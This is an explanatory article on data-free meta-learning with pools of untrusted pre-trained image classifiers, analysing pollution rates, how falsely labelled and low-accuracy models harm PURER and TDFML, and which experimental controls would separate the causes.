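# Learning from pools of untrusted pre-trained models: pollution rates, transfer and defences

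## How does a learner use a pool of pre-trained models?

Data-free meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from other people's trained models instead of from data. The models are usually image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a probability for each class on a fixed list. Their makers publish them, and someone else gathers some of them into a model pool and uses it to train a new network that can learn an unfamiliar classification task from a few examples.

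People who assemble a pool of pre-trained models seldom know how the models were made. Some models may have false labels, perform worse than their makers claim, or have been deliberately tampered with. The pool's pollution rate is the share of such models in it. How much harm they do depends on how the learner extracts information from a model, so we start with a pool that contains none of them.

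Privacy is the usual reason someone has models but no data. A hospital may be allowed to publish a network that sorts X-rays but not the X-rays themselves. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Free*, add security risks and usage rights as reasons, and point to GitHub and Hugging Face, where individuals and institutions post task-specific models without the training sets. As a result, they note, a user who has no data for a model has no direct way to check its quality.

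### Tasks, and two ways to adapt to them

The basic unit is the N-way K-shot task, a classification task with N classes and K labelled examples of each. A 5-way 1-shot task has five labelled pictures, one per class, and random guessing gets 20% of the answers right. A network adapts to the task using the labelled examples, called the support set. Its score is its accuracy on the query set, which contains other pictures of the same classes.

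The meta-learner is the network that goes through this exercise on a long series of tasks. The aim is to find weights from which it can adapt quickly and well to the next task, and performance on any single training task matters only insofar as it serves that aim.

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) adapts by gradient steps. Write θ for the meta-learner's weights, S for the support set, Q for the query set and L for the average classification loss. An inner loop takes one or a few steps downhill on the support set:

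$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(S;\theta)$$

Here α is the step size. An outer loop then changes the original weights θ so that the adapted weights θ′ do better on the query set:

$$\min_\theta \; L(Q;\theta')$$

The outer loop therefore favours starting points that perform well after adaptation, regardless of their accuracy before it. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") is a variant that needs less computation because its inner loop adjusts only the last layer, which turns features into class scores. The rest of the network changes only in the outer loop.

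ProtoNet (prototypical networks) needs no gradient step to adapt. The meta-learner is a feature extractor f that maps each picture to a point in space. For each class c, ProtoNet averages the points of the support pictures and so obtains a class centre, C. A query picture x then gets a probability for each class according to its distance from the centres:

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(x)-C_c\rVert)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\lVert f(x)-C_{c'}\rVert)}$$

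The learner assigns each picture to the class with the nearest centre. Training shapes f so that it maps pictures of the same class close together, including pictures of classes it has never processed.

### One round of training without data

MAML, ANIL and ProtoNet all need tasks to train on, and a model pool contains none. An early approach avoided tasks by training a second network to fuse the models' weights. PURER (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Architecture, Dataset and Model-Scale Agnostic Data-free Meta-Learning*) instead creates tasks by model inversion, which generates synthetic inputs that a given model assigns to a chosen class. A later method with the same lead author, TDFML (SPAN in its first version; Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023, *Task-Distributionally Robust Data-Free Meta-Learning*), keeps this basic design. One round works roughly as follows.

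1. The program draws a model M from the pool, say a classifier for five kinds of animal.
2. It chooses target labels: so many pictures of the first class, so many of the second, and so on.
3. It starts from random noise, feeds the noise to M, and compares M's output with the target labels. Then it changes the images, leaving M's weights as they are, so that the output moves towards the targets. It repeats this many times.
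4. It splits the resulting labelled images into a support set and a query set. Together they make up a pseudo task.
5. The meta-learner adapts on the support set, and its weights take a step that lowers its loss on the query set.

Everything hangs on step 3. The loss that guides the images X̂ towards their labels Y has three parts:

$$\mathrm{CE}(M(\hat X),Y) \;+\; \lambda_R \sum_l \left( \lVert \mu_l(\hat X)-\mu_l^{BN}\rVert + \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat X)-\sigma_l^{2,BN}\rVert \right) \;-\; \lambda_{task}\, L_{task}(\hat X;\theta)$$

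CE is the cross-entropy classification loss, which is small when M confidently assigns the images to the chosen classes. It is a weak guide on its own because many patterns that look like static to a human also give a low loss.

The middle term makes up for some of that. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and, during training, store a running mean and variance of those signals. These statistics stay in the model file, so they retain some information about the training images after the images themselves are gone. The term penalises the difference between the stored values and the mean μ and variance σ² that the synthetic images produce at each layer l. On CIFAR-FS, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs, Hu and colleagues measured 49.62% accuracy on 5-way 5-shot tasks without any such regulariser and 58.25% with this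 term. Two generic image penalties, one on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and one on large pixel values, changed accuracy by about half a percentage point in either direction.

The last term carries a minus sign, so the images improve on it when the meta-learner's loss goes up. Its job is to make the pseudo tasks hard. Without it, inversion may keep producing tasks that the meta-learner has already mastered. PURER applies the term only some of the time, as its full objective shows:

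$$\min_\theta \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\in D}\left[-L_{inv}(D) + \mathbb{I}(\Omega)\, L_{outer}(T;\theta)\right]$$

D is the small set of synthetic images from which PURER samples each task T. L_inv is the inversion loss (classification, batch-normalisation matching and the two pixel penalties), and L_outer is the query loss after adaptation. PURER optimises the images to be hard for the meta-learner while staying recognisable to their source models, and trains the meta-learner to perform well on them. The switch 𝕀(Ω) is 1 when the meta-learner's loss has not fallen for six iterations in a row and 0 otherwise, so tasks get harder only once progress has stalled. In the PURER paper's tests on MiniImageNet, a second benchmark, this curriculum raised 5-way 5-shot accuracy from 33.77% to 36.70%.

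PURER makes its images by adjusting the pixels of its image set directly, one gradient step per iteration. TDFML trains a new generator, a small network that turns noise and a label into an image, for each drawn model and keeps the batch with the lowest loss. Both methods are slow. Wei and colleagues report that inversion usually takes hundreds of passes through the source model for each task, and they cut this to five adaptation steps by training one generator across the whole pool. Inversion also needs gradients, and therefore access to the model's weights. If the owner offers only a query interface, the learner can estimate the gradients from many queries, with some loss of accuracy. Under that restriction, TDFML's 5-way 5-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 51.36%.

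Training on synthetic images gives much lower accuracy than training on real ones even when the pool is unpolluted, and pollution lowers it further. With ProtoNet as the meta-learner, TDFML scored 58.25% on CIFAR-FS, while the same meta-learner trained on real images scored 67.62%. On MiniImageNet the figures were 43.97% and 62.23%. Hu and colleagues treat the real-data results as an upper bound.

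### How researchers test transfer

Hu and colleagues measure transfer accuracy, the average accuracy on new tasks whose classes were absent from training. They use CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet, which each contain 100 classes with 600 images per class. The standard split reserves 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for the final test. For their main experiments, they trained 100 models on 100 tasks sampled from the training classes and put the models in the pool without the images. After meta-training, they sampled 600 tasks from the test classes. The meta-learner adapts to each task on a real support set and then classifies real query images, and they report its average accuracy over the 600 tasks. The pool models and the meta-learner are all Conv4 networks, which have four convolutional blocks with 32 filters each and are tiny by current standards.

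Each result consists of two test accuracies. BEST is the accuracy of the checkpoint (the saved copy of the weights) that scored highest on the validation tasks, and LAST is the accuracy at the final iteration. "Data-free" here means free of the models' own training data, and the protocol allows a few validation tasks with classes of their own. BEST slightly overstates a method's performance because finding that checkpoint requires labelled validation tasks. A user without any would have to stop at an iteration fixed in advance, so LAST is the relevant number for that user.

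The table gives both for 5-way 5-shot tasks, with ProtoNet as the meta-learner and a pool of only trustworthy models. The second column shows results for a classifier trained from scratch on each test task's support set, without the pool.

| Benchmark | From scratch | PURER, BEST | PURER, LAST | TDFML, BEST | TDFML, LAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 34.77% | 52.67% | 40.53% | 57.11% | 55.69% |
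| MiniImageNet | 28.10% | 41.00% | 31.32% | 42.93% | 41.28% |
| VGG-Flower (flowers) | 48.18% | 68.01% | 64.51% | 71.12% | 70.60% |
| CUB (birds) | 29.89% | 45.36% | 35.32% | 48.68% | 47.64% |

### Task-distribution shift

Even with no bad models in the pool, PURER's accuracy drops by about ten points or more from BEST to LAST on three of the four benchmarks. With one example per class, it ended at 27.01% on CIFAR-FS, below the 28.59% of a classifier trained from scratch, so a user who trained to the end would have done better without the pool.

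Hu and colleagues call the cause task-distribution shift. As the synthetic images change, the meta-learner trains on the newest tasks and gradually loses what it learned from earlier ones. They attribute much of the problem to the adversarial training between images and meta-learner, because images optimised to be difficult can end up far from their starting point.

The adversarial contest is probably not the only cause of the decline. The first version of TDFML has no adversarial term in its generator's loss, yet a stripped-down variant trained only on fresh tasks still fell from 50.31% to 39.22% on CIFAR-FS. Training on a changing stream of tasks seems to be enough to cause forgetting. The PURER paper had already reported a late decline in runs without the curriculum. It attributed this to overfitting on tasks of a single difficulty and presented the curriculum as the cure. But the curriculum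 did not prevent the decline over the 60,000 iterations of the later experiments.

TDFML's remedy is a memory of 20 past tasks. Storage alone hardly helped, as the stripped-down variant with a memory still dropped from 51.23% at best to 41.54% at the end. Recombination, which joins classes from different stored tasks into a task that no single model in the pool could have produced, raised these figures to 54.91% and 53.52%. Training on the source model's full probabilities for new tasks, instead of bare labels, raised them further to the 57.11% and 55.69% in the table.

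Here, "task-distribution shift" means the forgetting during training. In the PURER paper, Hu and colleagues use the term for the gap between synthetic training tasks and real test tasks, which they narrow with a calibration step at test time. The forgetting matters in any experiment with polluted pools, because a drop in LAST combines the damage from bad models with a decline that would also have occurred with a clean pool.

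### What the models in a pool have in common

Learners outside data-free meta-learning also use collections of untrusted models. Whether their defences would work in data-free meta-learning depends on what the models share, because a learner can only compare models on something they have in common.

In data-free meta-learning, the models may share nothing except the type of input, such as colour photographs. One model's third output may stand for otters and another's for tractors, so the learner can't combine their outputs by voting. Their weights do not correspond either. Hu and colleagues tried averaging the weights and fine-tuning the result on each test task, but accuracy fell from 36.92% with ten models to 28.16% with fifty and 27.04% with a hundred, compared with 34.77% for training from scratch. Taking a median of the weights would have the same problem. Inversion avoids it by turning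 each model into pictures, which have a common format. It also works with different architectures. A pool split evenly among Conv4 and two larger designs gave 57.02% accuracy, compared with 57.11% for Conv4 alone. The learner can still compare the effect that each model's pictures have on the meta-learner, but it needs trusted reference data, a small set of correctly labelled examples, to judge whether an effect is good or bad. Without such data, it can inspect each model in isolation.

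A learner can do more with a pool whose models all predict the same classes, because it can compare their outputs directly. Suppose ten clinics each publish a classifier for the same list of skin conditions. Even if the architectures differ, the learner can run all ten on an unlabelled picture, take a majority vote or a median, and flag a model that repeatedly disagrees with the rest. However, honest clinics with different patients will also disagree, and a vote gives no protection once the bad models are in the majority or make the same errors.

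A learner can compare models most closely when they all started from the same weights. This is usual in model merging, where people fine-tune copies of one base model and combine the results, and in federated learning, where many devices train copies of a central model and send back their changes. Each model is then the base plus a modest change, and the changes usually line up well enough to combine weight by weight. The learner can average them, take the median for each weight, or discard a change of unusual size or direction, all without running the models on any inputs. These methods require every contributor to have started from the same base, which is rarely true of models that strangers upload to a public site.

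Real pools do not always fit one category. In federated learning, models usually share both classes and starting weights. The benchmark pools of data-free meta-learning also overlap more than their description suggests. With a hundred 5-way models drawn from 64 classes, each class appears in about eight models on average. Downloaded models may have no such overlap. Hu and colleagues ran one test of this case, with four public models, each trained on a different dataset, and 600 tasks from four other datasets. On 5-way 5-shot tasks, TDFML's accuracy peaked at 52.55% and ended at 51.62%, while PURER's peaked at 47.12% and ended at 39.71%. However, the pool was very small and included no deliberately bad models.

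## What is a pollution rate, and what does it leave out?

If a pool holds g trustworthy models and b untrustworthy ones, its pollution rate r is

$$r = \frac{b}{g+b}$$

Hu and colleagues introduced the term "pollution rate" to data-free meta-learning and tested rates of 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, with a basic pool of 100 models. They knew the rate because they put the bad models in the pool themselves, but someone who downloads a hundred classifiers without any data to test them wouldn't know how many are bad.

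An untrusted model is not necessarily untrustworthy, because "untrusted" describes only what the user knows about it. A pool collected entirely from strangers may be untrusted and still have a pollution rate of zero.

### Two recipes for a bad model

To make falsely labelled models, Hu and colleagues trained classifiers on five datasets unrelated to CIFAR-FS, then labelled the classifiers with class names from CIFAR-FS. The datasets were EuroSAT (satellite images of land), ISIC (photographs of skin lesions), ChestX (chest X-rays), Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets) and MNIST (handwritten digits). For example, a network trained to distinguish 3s from 8s might enter the pool labelled as one that distinguishes otters from tractors. Such a network may be very good at the task it was trained on, even though its description is false.

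Low-accuracy models have the right class names but hardly recognise the classes. The ordinary pool models train at a learning rate of 0.01 for 60 epochs, or passes through the data. To make the low-accuracy ones, Hu and colleagues changed the learning rate and the number of epochs, and added a model to the pool if its test accuracy was below 25%, compared with 20% for guessing.

Both recipes are extreme. Neither produces a classifier that swaps the names of otters and seals, or a model advertised at 90% accuracy that achieves 60%. Such mistakes are probably more common on public sites than satellite images labelled as animals. The recipes also leave out backdoored models, which pass an ordinary accuracy test. The experiments use the two kinds of bad model in separate pools, so they don't test a mixture.

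### Replacement or addition

Hu and colleagues write that they "integrated" untrusted models into the pool. They do not say whether these models replaced good ones or were added alongside them, which makes a large difference.

With replacement, the pool stays at 100 models. At a 20% rate it contains 80 good models and 20 bad ones. With addition, all 100 good models stay, and the number of bad models needed is

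$$b = g\,\frac{r}{1-r}$$

That means 25 bad models at 20%, and 400 in a pool of 500 at 80%. This is computationally feasible because the models are tiny and quick to train. The table covers all five rates. Its last column gives the average number of training classes, out of 64, that the good models would still cover after replacement (calculated below).

| Pollution rate | Replacement: good / bad | Addition: good / bad | Classes covered after replacement |
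|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 / 10 | 100 / 11 | 64.0 |
| 20% | 80 / 20 | 100 / 25 | 63.9 |
| 40% | 60 / 40 | 100 / 67 | 63.5 |
| 60% | 40 / 60 | 100 / 150 | 61.5 |
| 80% | 20 / 80 | 100 / 400 | 51.4 |

At an 80% pollution rate, a learner that draws every model equally often gets one task in five from good models, whether bad models are added to the pool or replace good ones. Those tasks come from a hundred different models under addition but only twenty under replacement, so replacement removes good material as well as introducing bad.

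The second loss matters even without pollution. When Hu and colleagues varied the size of a clean pool, TDFML's best 5-way 5-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS was 49.83% with ten models, 52.41% with fifty and 57.11% with a hundred. Replacing 80% of a hundred models leaves twenty good ones, so a learner that ignored every bad model would still lose roughly five to seven points.

For comparison, TDFML without its trust filter lost about 16 points at that rate in the 2023 experiments with falsely labelled models. Under replacement, the smaller supply of good models might explain 30 to 45% of the loss. For the 1-shot tasks in the later journal version, the same estimate is 20 to 30%. These figures are rough because the effects of having fewer good models and having bad ones in the pool may not simply add up. Under addition, the supply of good models does not shrink, so the whole loss comes from the bad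 models and the training time they take up.

The pollution rate does not measure the size of the pool. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues let the pool grow to three times its original size during training while holding the rate constant. A pool that started with 80 good and 20 bad models would end with 240 and 60. The rate is 20% in both cases, but the larger pool has three times as many good models to learn from.

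### Class coverage

Pool size matters partly because a larger pool usually covers more classes. Hu and colleagues define the cover rate as the number of distinct classes in the pool divided by the maximum number available. As they added models, accuracy rose roughly in step with the cover rate, and it kept rising after the cover rate reached 100%. They attribute the later gains to the richer information that additional models provide about how classes relate to one another.

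How fast does replacement reduce coverage? If each model learns five of the 64 training classes, picked at random as in the pool of Wei and colleagues, a given class is missing from any one model with probability 59/64. The expected number of classes that n good models cover is therefore

$$64\left(1-\left(\tfrac{59}{64}\right)^{n}\right)$$

This formula gives the last column of the table. Up to a rate of 40%, random replacement removes less than one class, because each class appears in so many models. At 80% it removes twelve or thirteen. Class coverage is therefore a confounder mainly at the highest rates, and someone who compares 60% with 80% may be measuring the effect of missing classes as well as that of bad models.

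Replacement also reduces the number of good models per class, from about eight in the clean pool to about six at a 20% pollution rate and fewer than two at 80%. This number may matter as well as coverage. By the same formula, fifty models already cover about 63 classes, yet TDFML gained almost five points when the clean pool grew from fifty to a hundred.

These are averages, and individual classes can be much worse off. Suppose the 20 falsely labelled models in a pool of 100 are each labelled with five CIFAR-FS classes at random. Then about three of the 64 classes will have at least as many falsely labelled models as correctly labelled ones. An attacker could do more damage by choosing which models to replace. Replacing just the eight or so that recognise otters would leave no model in the pool that does, at a pollution rate of only 8%.

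If the models in the benchmark pools shared no classes, each replacement would remove the replaced model's classes from the pool, and coverage would fall in direct proportion to the pollution rate.

### Severity and exposure

Two pools with the same pollution rate can do very different amounts of harm, because the rate counts every bad model equally. A model with 24% accuracy counts the same as one with 20%, and a disguised digit classifier counts the same as a disguised satellite classifier, although satellite images have more in common with colour photographs than digits do.

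Nor does the rate take account of how often the learner uses each model. If it draws model i with probability p_i, its exposure to bad models is

$$q = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{bad}} p_i$$

If the learner draws every model with equal probability, its exposure q equals the pollution rate r. If it draws each of the 20 bad models in a pool of 100 twice as often as each good one, q rises to 40/120, or one third, while r is still one fifth. A filter that works lowers q below r, but q exceeds r if the filter mistakenly favours bad models. Hu and colleagues track 1 − q, which they call the robust sampling rate, to check whether their trust filter comes to favour good models. This rate would also be informative for a learner without a filter.

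TDFML's recombination step spreads the contamination over more tasks. If a fraction q of the stored tasks comes from bad models, and TDFML picks each class from a random stored task, the chance that a new five-class task contains at least one bad class is about

$$1-(1-q)^5$$

The share of recombined five-class tasks with at least one bad class is 41% when q is 10%, 67% when it is 20% and 92% when it is 40%. The share of bad classes stays at q on average, so recombination replaces a few wholly bad tasks with a larger share of partly bad ones. It is not known whether one bad class in each of five tasks harms a learner more than five bad classes in a single task, because the published experiments do not separate the two cases.

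### Three similar percentages

Other fields use percentages that look like a pollution rate but count different things, so a result at 20% in one field is weak evidence of what happens at 20% in another.

A pollution rate is most similar to the share of wrong labels in a dataset. If all models supply equally many synthetic images, a pool with 20% falsely labelled models yields a training set with 20% wrong labels. But ordinary labelling mistakes are scattered, so in a class of 600 photographs with 120 wrong ones, the learner still has 480 right ones to offset them. A falsely labelled model gets every image wrong. Wei and colleagues generate 20 images per class, so a falsely labelled five-class model produces 100 wrong images, with no correct image in the same task to offset them. The analogy fails altogether for low-accuracy models, because their problem is that the images barely show the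 named class.

Statisticians who study outliers often start from a model that Peter Huber proposed in the 1960s. The data come from a mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

where P is the distribution of interest, Q is anything at all, and ε is the contamination fraction. For a fixed sample size this resembles replacement, because a larger ε means fewer good observations. But each observation is good or bad at random, so a sample of 100 with ε = 20% contains about 20 bad ones, sometimes 15 and sometimes 25, whereas a pollution rate fixes the number exactly. The more important difference is the freedom of Q. A guarantee under Huber's model holds for the worst Q that anyone could devise. An experiment with a polluted pool tests one particular Q, such as MNIST classifiers with false names, which nobody has optimised to do damage. Good accuracy at a 40% pollution rate is therefore much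 weaker evidence of robustness than a proof for ε = 40% would be.

In federated learning, the corresponding figure is the share of Byzantine clients, which are devices that may send the central server anything. These clients may coordinate, observe the honest devices and change tactics every round. A polluted model pool is easier to handle in this respect, because each model is a fixed file that cannot respond to the learner's progress. But a pool is harder to check. When 20% of clients are Byzantine, the server receives four honest updates to the same weights for every bad one and can compare them. A model pool offers no such comparison, and a model falsely described as an otter classifier may be the only one in the pool for otters. A matching percentage therefore does not mean that the tolerance limits proved for clients apply to model pools.

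### What to report beside the rate

A paper that tests polluted pools should report how many good and bad models it used, whether the bad ones replaced good ones, how many classes the good models cover, and how many good models there are per class. For the bad models, it should give each one's source dataset, claimed accuracy and measured accuracy, and how often the learner drew them. Repeating the experiment with different random pools would also help, especially at high pollution rates, because one set of twenty good models may cover several more classes than another.

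The most useful addition would be a control run with only the good models. If the bad models replaced good ones, each pollution rate needs its own control, with 90, 80, 60, 40 and 20 good models. These controls would be practical to run. Hu and colleagues used a single consumer graphics card for their experiments and report about 2.65 hours per 10,000 iterations for TDFML without its filter. A full run of 60,000 iterations would take about 16 hours, and all five controls would take a little over three days.

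Such a control can change the conclusion. Suppose a clean pool of 100 models gives 57% accuracy, and replacing 80 of them with bad ones lowers it to 41%. Without a control, the bad models appear to cause the whole 16-point drop. If the remaining 20 good models give 51% on their own, then losing the other 80 good models accounts for six of those points and adding the bad ones accounts for ten.

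## Why does a bad model harm the learner?

A bad model harms the learner through the training tasks that inversion makes from it. Hu and colleagues call this task-distribution corruption, meaning that tasks from untrusted models make the training mix less like the tasks the learner will face later. They attribute the harm from low-accuracy models to images without useful features, and the harm from falsely labelled models to images with the wrong names. The first explanation is plausible. The second depends on the learner using the names, which it hardly does in TDFML.

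### Low-accuracy models

If a model recognises otters by their fur and whiskers, inverting it produces "otter" images with something like fur and whiskers. A five-class model with 24% accuracy has learned almost no such features. As Hu and colleagues explain in the 2023 version, if a model can't recognise a dog, inversion can't extract a dog's distinguishing features from it.

The inversion loss is unlikely to expose such a model. It measures how well the images agree with the model, and an optimiser that can change every pixel can often find a pattern that fits even a poor model. The batch-normalisation term probably still works, because these models trained on real CIFAR-FS photographs. The images would therefore probably have roughly the colours and contrast of photographs, but arbitrary differences between the classes.

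The meta-learner can still solve tasks made from such images because the support and query sets come from the same model, so a patch of colour that marks "otter" in one also marks it in the other. Training then rewards the meta-learner for detecting a pattern that real otters don't have. On new tasks, TDFML also trains the meta-learner to match the source model's full probabilities, but a low-accuracy model's probabilities contain little information about which classes resemble each other.

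In the journal version, Hu and colleagues illustrate the corruption with synthetic pictures made with CLIP, a large network trained on images and captions. They used CLIP because the features of large models tend to be closer to human perception. The models in their pools are Conv4 networks, which are far smaller, so the pictures help explain the idea but are not evidence of what inversion recovers from a Conv4 network with 24% accuracy.

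Better-looking images do not reliably produce a better learner. In the PURER paper, Hu and colleagues show that ResNet-18, a deeper network than Conv4, yields visibly better images. But when they replaced a pool of Conv4 models with a mixture of Conv4, ResNet-10 and ResNet-18, 5-way 5-shot accuracy fell from 51.95% to 49.08% on CIFAR-FS and from 40.86% to 35.19% on MiniImageNet. Only the 1-shot result on CIFAR-FS improved, by half a percentage point.

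### False names as label noise

Hu and colleagues illustrate falsely labelled models with crop diseases and flowers, where pictures of one are labelled as the other. They treat this as label noise, meaning wrong labels in the training data. Wrong labels in the support set make the meta-learner adapt badly to the task. In the query set, they distort the loss, so the outer loop moves the weights in a misleading direction.

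Wrong labels scattered over individual pictures do have these effects, and for ProtoNet the support-set damage is easy to calculate. Suppose a share ε of the support pictures in each of N classes really belongs to the other classes, in equal parts. On average, the gap between the centres of classes a and b becomes

$$C'_a - C'_b = \left(1-\frac{\varepsilon N}{N-1}\right)(C_a - C_b)$$

With five classes and 20% of labels wrong, the class centres move a quarter closer together on average. At 80%, the average centres coincide, and the support set no longer distinguishes the classes. Individual tasks vary around this average, most of all with one example per class, because a single wrong label then misplaces a centre.

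A wrong label in the query set pulls a picture towards the wrong centre. In a five-class task with random errors, the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of picture until the error rate reaches 80%. Below that rate, the gradients over many tasks therefore still favour the right class, though less strongly and with more variation.

Hu and colleagues cite earlier work on few-shot learning with noisy labels, but its findings about scattered errors don't directly apply to falsely labelled models, whose errors are systematic.

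### Do the names reach the learner?

The following argument is not one that Hu and colleagues make. It rests on the algorithms as they published them.

The labels in a few-shot task are only numbers from 1 to N, so a model whose outputs have the wrong class names can still produce a correctly labelled task. For example, an MNIST classifier for five digits might have its outputs named after five CIFAR-FS classes, with "otter" for the digit 3. Inversion produces pictures of the five digits, and the program splits them into a support set and a query set. If the 3s are labelled 2 in the support set, they are also labelled 2 in the query set, so the meta-learner gets correct labels for telling the five digits apart.

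For ProtoNet this is exact. Let π be any renaming of the classes, applied to both the support set S and the query set Q. Then

$$L(\pi(Q);\,\pi(S),\theta) = L(Q;\,S,\theta)$$

The loss depends only on which pictures share a label. The other meta-learners don't use the label names either, since their outputs are also numbered.

A false class name can cause a contradiction only if the learner pools pictures from different models by class name. TDFML makes each new task from a single model, so the conflict described in the 2023 version of the TDFML paper does not arise within a task. In that example, someone presents a classifier for Mars and Jupiter as a classifier for dogs and cats, so pictures of Mars enter training as "dogs" and conflict with pictures of real dogs from another model.

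Recombination builds a new task from classes learned by different models, keeping each class separate. The program picks a random class from a random stored task and gives it the next free number in the new task. If the new task already contains that class, the program picks again. The published algorithm does not specify how the program recognises a repeat. If it compares names, it can miss repeats when the names are false. For example, two MNIST models may both have learned the digit 3, one under the name "otter" and the other under "tractor". A recombined task could then contain both and require the meta-learner to distinguish two classes that are both the digit 3.

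This contradiction would be real but rare at low pollution rates. Take the extreme case where every bad model is an MNIST classifier and the learner draws all models equally often. At a 10% pollution rate, about 1% of recombined five-class tasks would contain the same digit twice, rising to 4% at 20% and 49% at 80%. Repeats should be much less common in the real experiments, which use five source datasets.

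PURER is harder to judge because the paper doesn't state whether all models share one synthetic set. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the program draws some labels and then draws images with those labels from its small synthetic set. If all models share this set and the program files images by class name, the "otter" images could include both otters and digits. Some tasks would then have otters in the support set and digits in the query set, as the label-noise account requires.

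The question may hardly have arisen in Hu and colleagues' original PURER experiments, which used 13 five-class models, just enough to cover the 64 training classes with almost no overlap. The later polluted pools contain 100 models, so overlap is unavoidable. The code repository for *PURER* links to an extended version that handles larger pools with overlapping classes, and that version's code should show whether it combines images with the same class name.

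A false name can still do damage before training begins, because users choose models by their descriptions. Someone who wants to classify rare birds will look for bird and animal classifiers, and would leave out an honestly described digit classifier. If the digit classifier is named as a bird classifier, it can get into the pool, even if the learner ignores the name after that.

The argument also doesn't cover models trained on wrongly labelled data, which Hu and colleagues include among those with misleading labels. If half the "otter" pictures in a model's training set were seals, the error would be in the weights, and inversion might produce a blend of the two. Their false-label experiments test only renamed models.

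### Foreign data as the alternative explanation

If the names make little difference, the foreign data probably causes the harm. The meta-learner trains on digits, X-rays and satellite images, and then has to classify colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Hu and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, writing that even without a contradiction, the false "dog" images leave a large gap between the training distribution and real animals.

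Foreign data could harm the learner in two ways, even when its labels are correct. First, a Conv4 network has few filters, and those that specialise in pen strokes are not available for fur. Second, recombination may add to the problem by putting a digit in a task with four animals. The digit is easy to pick out by its lack of colour, so the meta-learner gets that class right without learning anything about animals.

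One experiment in the PURER paper suggests that mixing datasets can harm the learner even when every name is correct. Hu and colleagues built a pool from CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet models and tested the meta-learner on tasks from both datasets. Its 5-way 5-shot accuracy was 33.10%. Pools with the same mixture of architectures but only one dataset gave the 49.08% and 35.19% reported above, which average 42.1%, about nine percentage points higher than the combined pool.

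Some of that loss may have occurred because each dataset supplied only half as many models, if the pool stayed the same size. In a separate test on CIFAR-FS, reducing the pool from 13 models to six led to a loss of about four points. Mixing itself would then account for roughly five points, assuming the two datasets contributed equally to the test.

In the journal version, Hu and colleagues report on a pool of honestly named models from four datasets. Selecting the most accurate models gave 38.52% on MiniImageNet, against 43.97% with the trust filter. They explain that selecting by accuracy favours models from easier datasets, such as flowers, whose images differ more from the target. This suggests that even honest models can be unhelpful. However, the filter's results on CIFAR-FS and MiniImageNet are identical, to two decimal places, to those for pools containing only the matching dataset.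 It is unclear whether they come from a separate run, so the comparison deserves little weight.

### What the accuracy figures suggest

The table shows 5-way 1-shot accuracy on CIFAR-FS without the trust filter, as Hu and colleagues report in the journal version. The first row gives the BEST results for a clean pool.

| Pollution rate | PURER, false labels | TDFML, false labels | PURER, low accuracy | TDFML, low accuracy |
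|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.26% | 40.80% | 36.26% | 40.80% |
| 10% | 36.73% | 37.21% | 37.21% | 37.79% |
| 20% | 35.42% | 35.92% | 36.59% | 36.92% |
| 40% | 34.37% | 34.97% | 35.18% | 35.88% |
| 60% | 33.02% | 33.86% | 34.24% | 34.92% |
| 80% | 31.87% | 32.51% | 32.75% | 33.34% |

Falsely labelled models do slightly more damage than low-accuracy ones at every pollution rate, but the difference is never much above one point, and each figure has a margin of about 0.7. Low-accuracy models have true names and come from the right dataset, so the gap would probably be wider if contradictions between names were a major source of harm. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since the two kinds of model could cause similar losses for unrelated reasons.

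At 10% pollution, TDFML loses 3.6 points to falsely labelled models while PURER loses nothing, and TDFML's lead shrinks from 4.5 points to half a point. An important difference is that only TDFML uses recombination, which at this rate puts at least one bad class into about 41% of the recombined tasks. Even in the extreme case above, only 1% of those tasks would contain a repeated digit, so the loss probably has more to do with foreign classes in otherwise good tasks than with names. PURER and TDFML differ in other ways too, so running TDFML without recombination on the same polluted pool would be a better test.

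The drop was even larger for 5-shot tasks in the 2023 version, where a 10% pollution rate lowered TDFML's accuracy by almost ten points, to 47.51%. A few bad models thus did about as much damage as shrinking a clean pool from a hundred models to ten, far more than the wasted training time would explain. The size of the drop needs confirmation, though, because the result seems sensitive to details of the set-up. On the same test with 1-shot tasks, the reported accuracy rose from 34.37% in 2023 to 37.21% in the journal version.

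Bad models may have a small benefit. Hu and colleagues found that PURER's late decline is milder in a polluted pool, although its peak is much lower. They compare this to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case among several possible data distributions. On this view, foreign tasks prepare the meta-learner for changes in the task distribution. That fits the foreign-data explanation better than the label-noise one, because there is no obvious reason why contradictory labels would help. However, the decline could also be milder because a learner with a lower peak has less accuracy to lose.

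### Two controls that would separate the explanations

The experiments with falsely labelled models change the data and the names together. Separating their effects would require testing all four combinations of data and names, but Hu and colleagues tested only two. The figures below are for 5-way 5-shot tasks on CIFAR-FS in the 2023 version, without the trust filter.

| Added or substituted models | True names | False names |
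|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS models | 57.11% (clean pool) | Not run |
| Foreign models, 20% pollution rate | Not run | 46.79% |

The first missing control would add the same foreign models to the pool under their own class names. Accuracy should return to nearly the level of a clean pool with the same number of good models if the false names cause the damage, but stay near 47% if the foreign data cause it.

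The second control would use accurate CIFAR-FS models and shuffle the names of 20% of them. The shuffle should exchange names between models, so that pooling by name produces contradictions. Accuracy should fall if label noise causes the harm, but stay close to 57% if foreign data does, because the images are unchanged.

The prediction for TDFML can be stricter. Its new tasks don't use names, so two runs with the same random seeds should give identical results whether the names are true or false, unless the check for repeats compares names. If it does, about 5% of recombined tasks would contain the same class twice when 20% of the models have shuffled names, and about 14% when 80% do. Any effect of the names should be limited to those tasks.

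The outcome would also affect what a pollution rate should count. If a digit classifier does as much damage when its description is true as when it is false, then a pool can be badly polluted for someone who wants to classify animals even if every model in it is accurate and correctly described.

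## Would a median or a learned average protect the learner?

One defence against bad models is robust aggregation, which combines the models' contributions using a rule that a few bad ones cannot shift far. Such rules work well on contributions that would roughly agree if everyone were honest. Most pools contain few such contributions, so the outcome depends more on what the learner aggregates than on which rule it uses.

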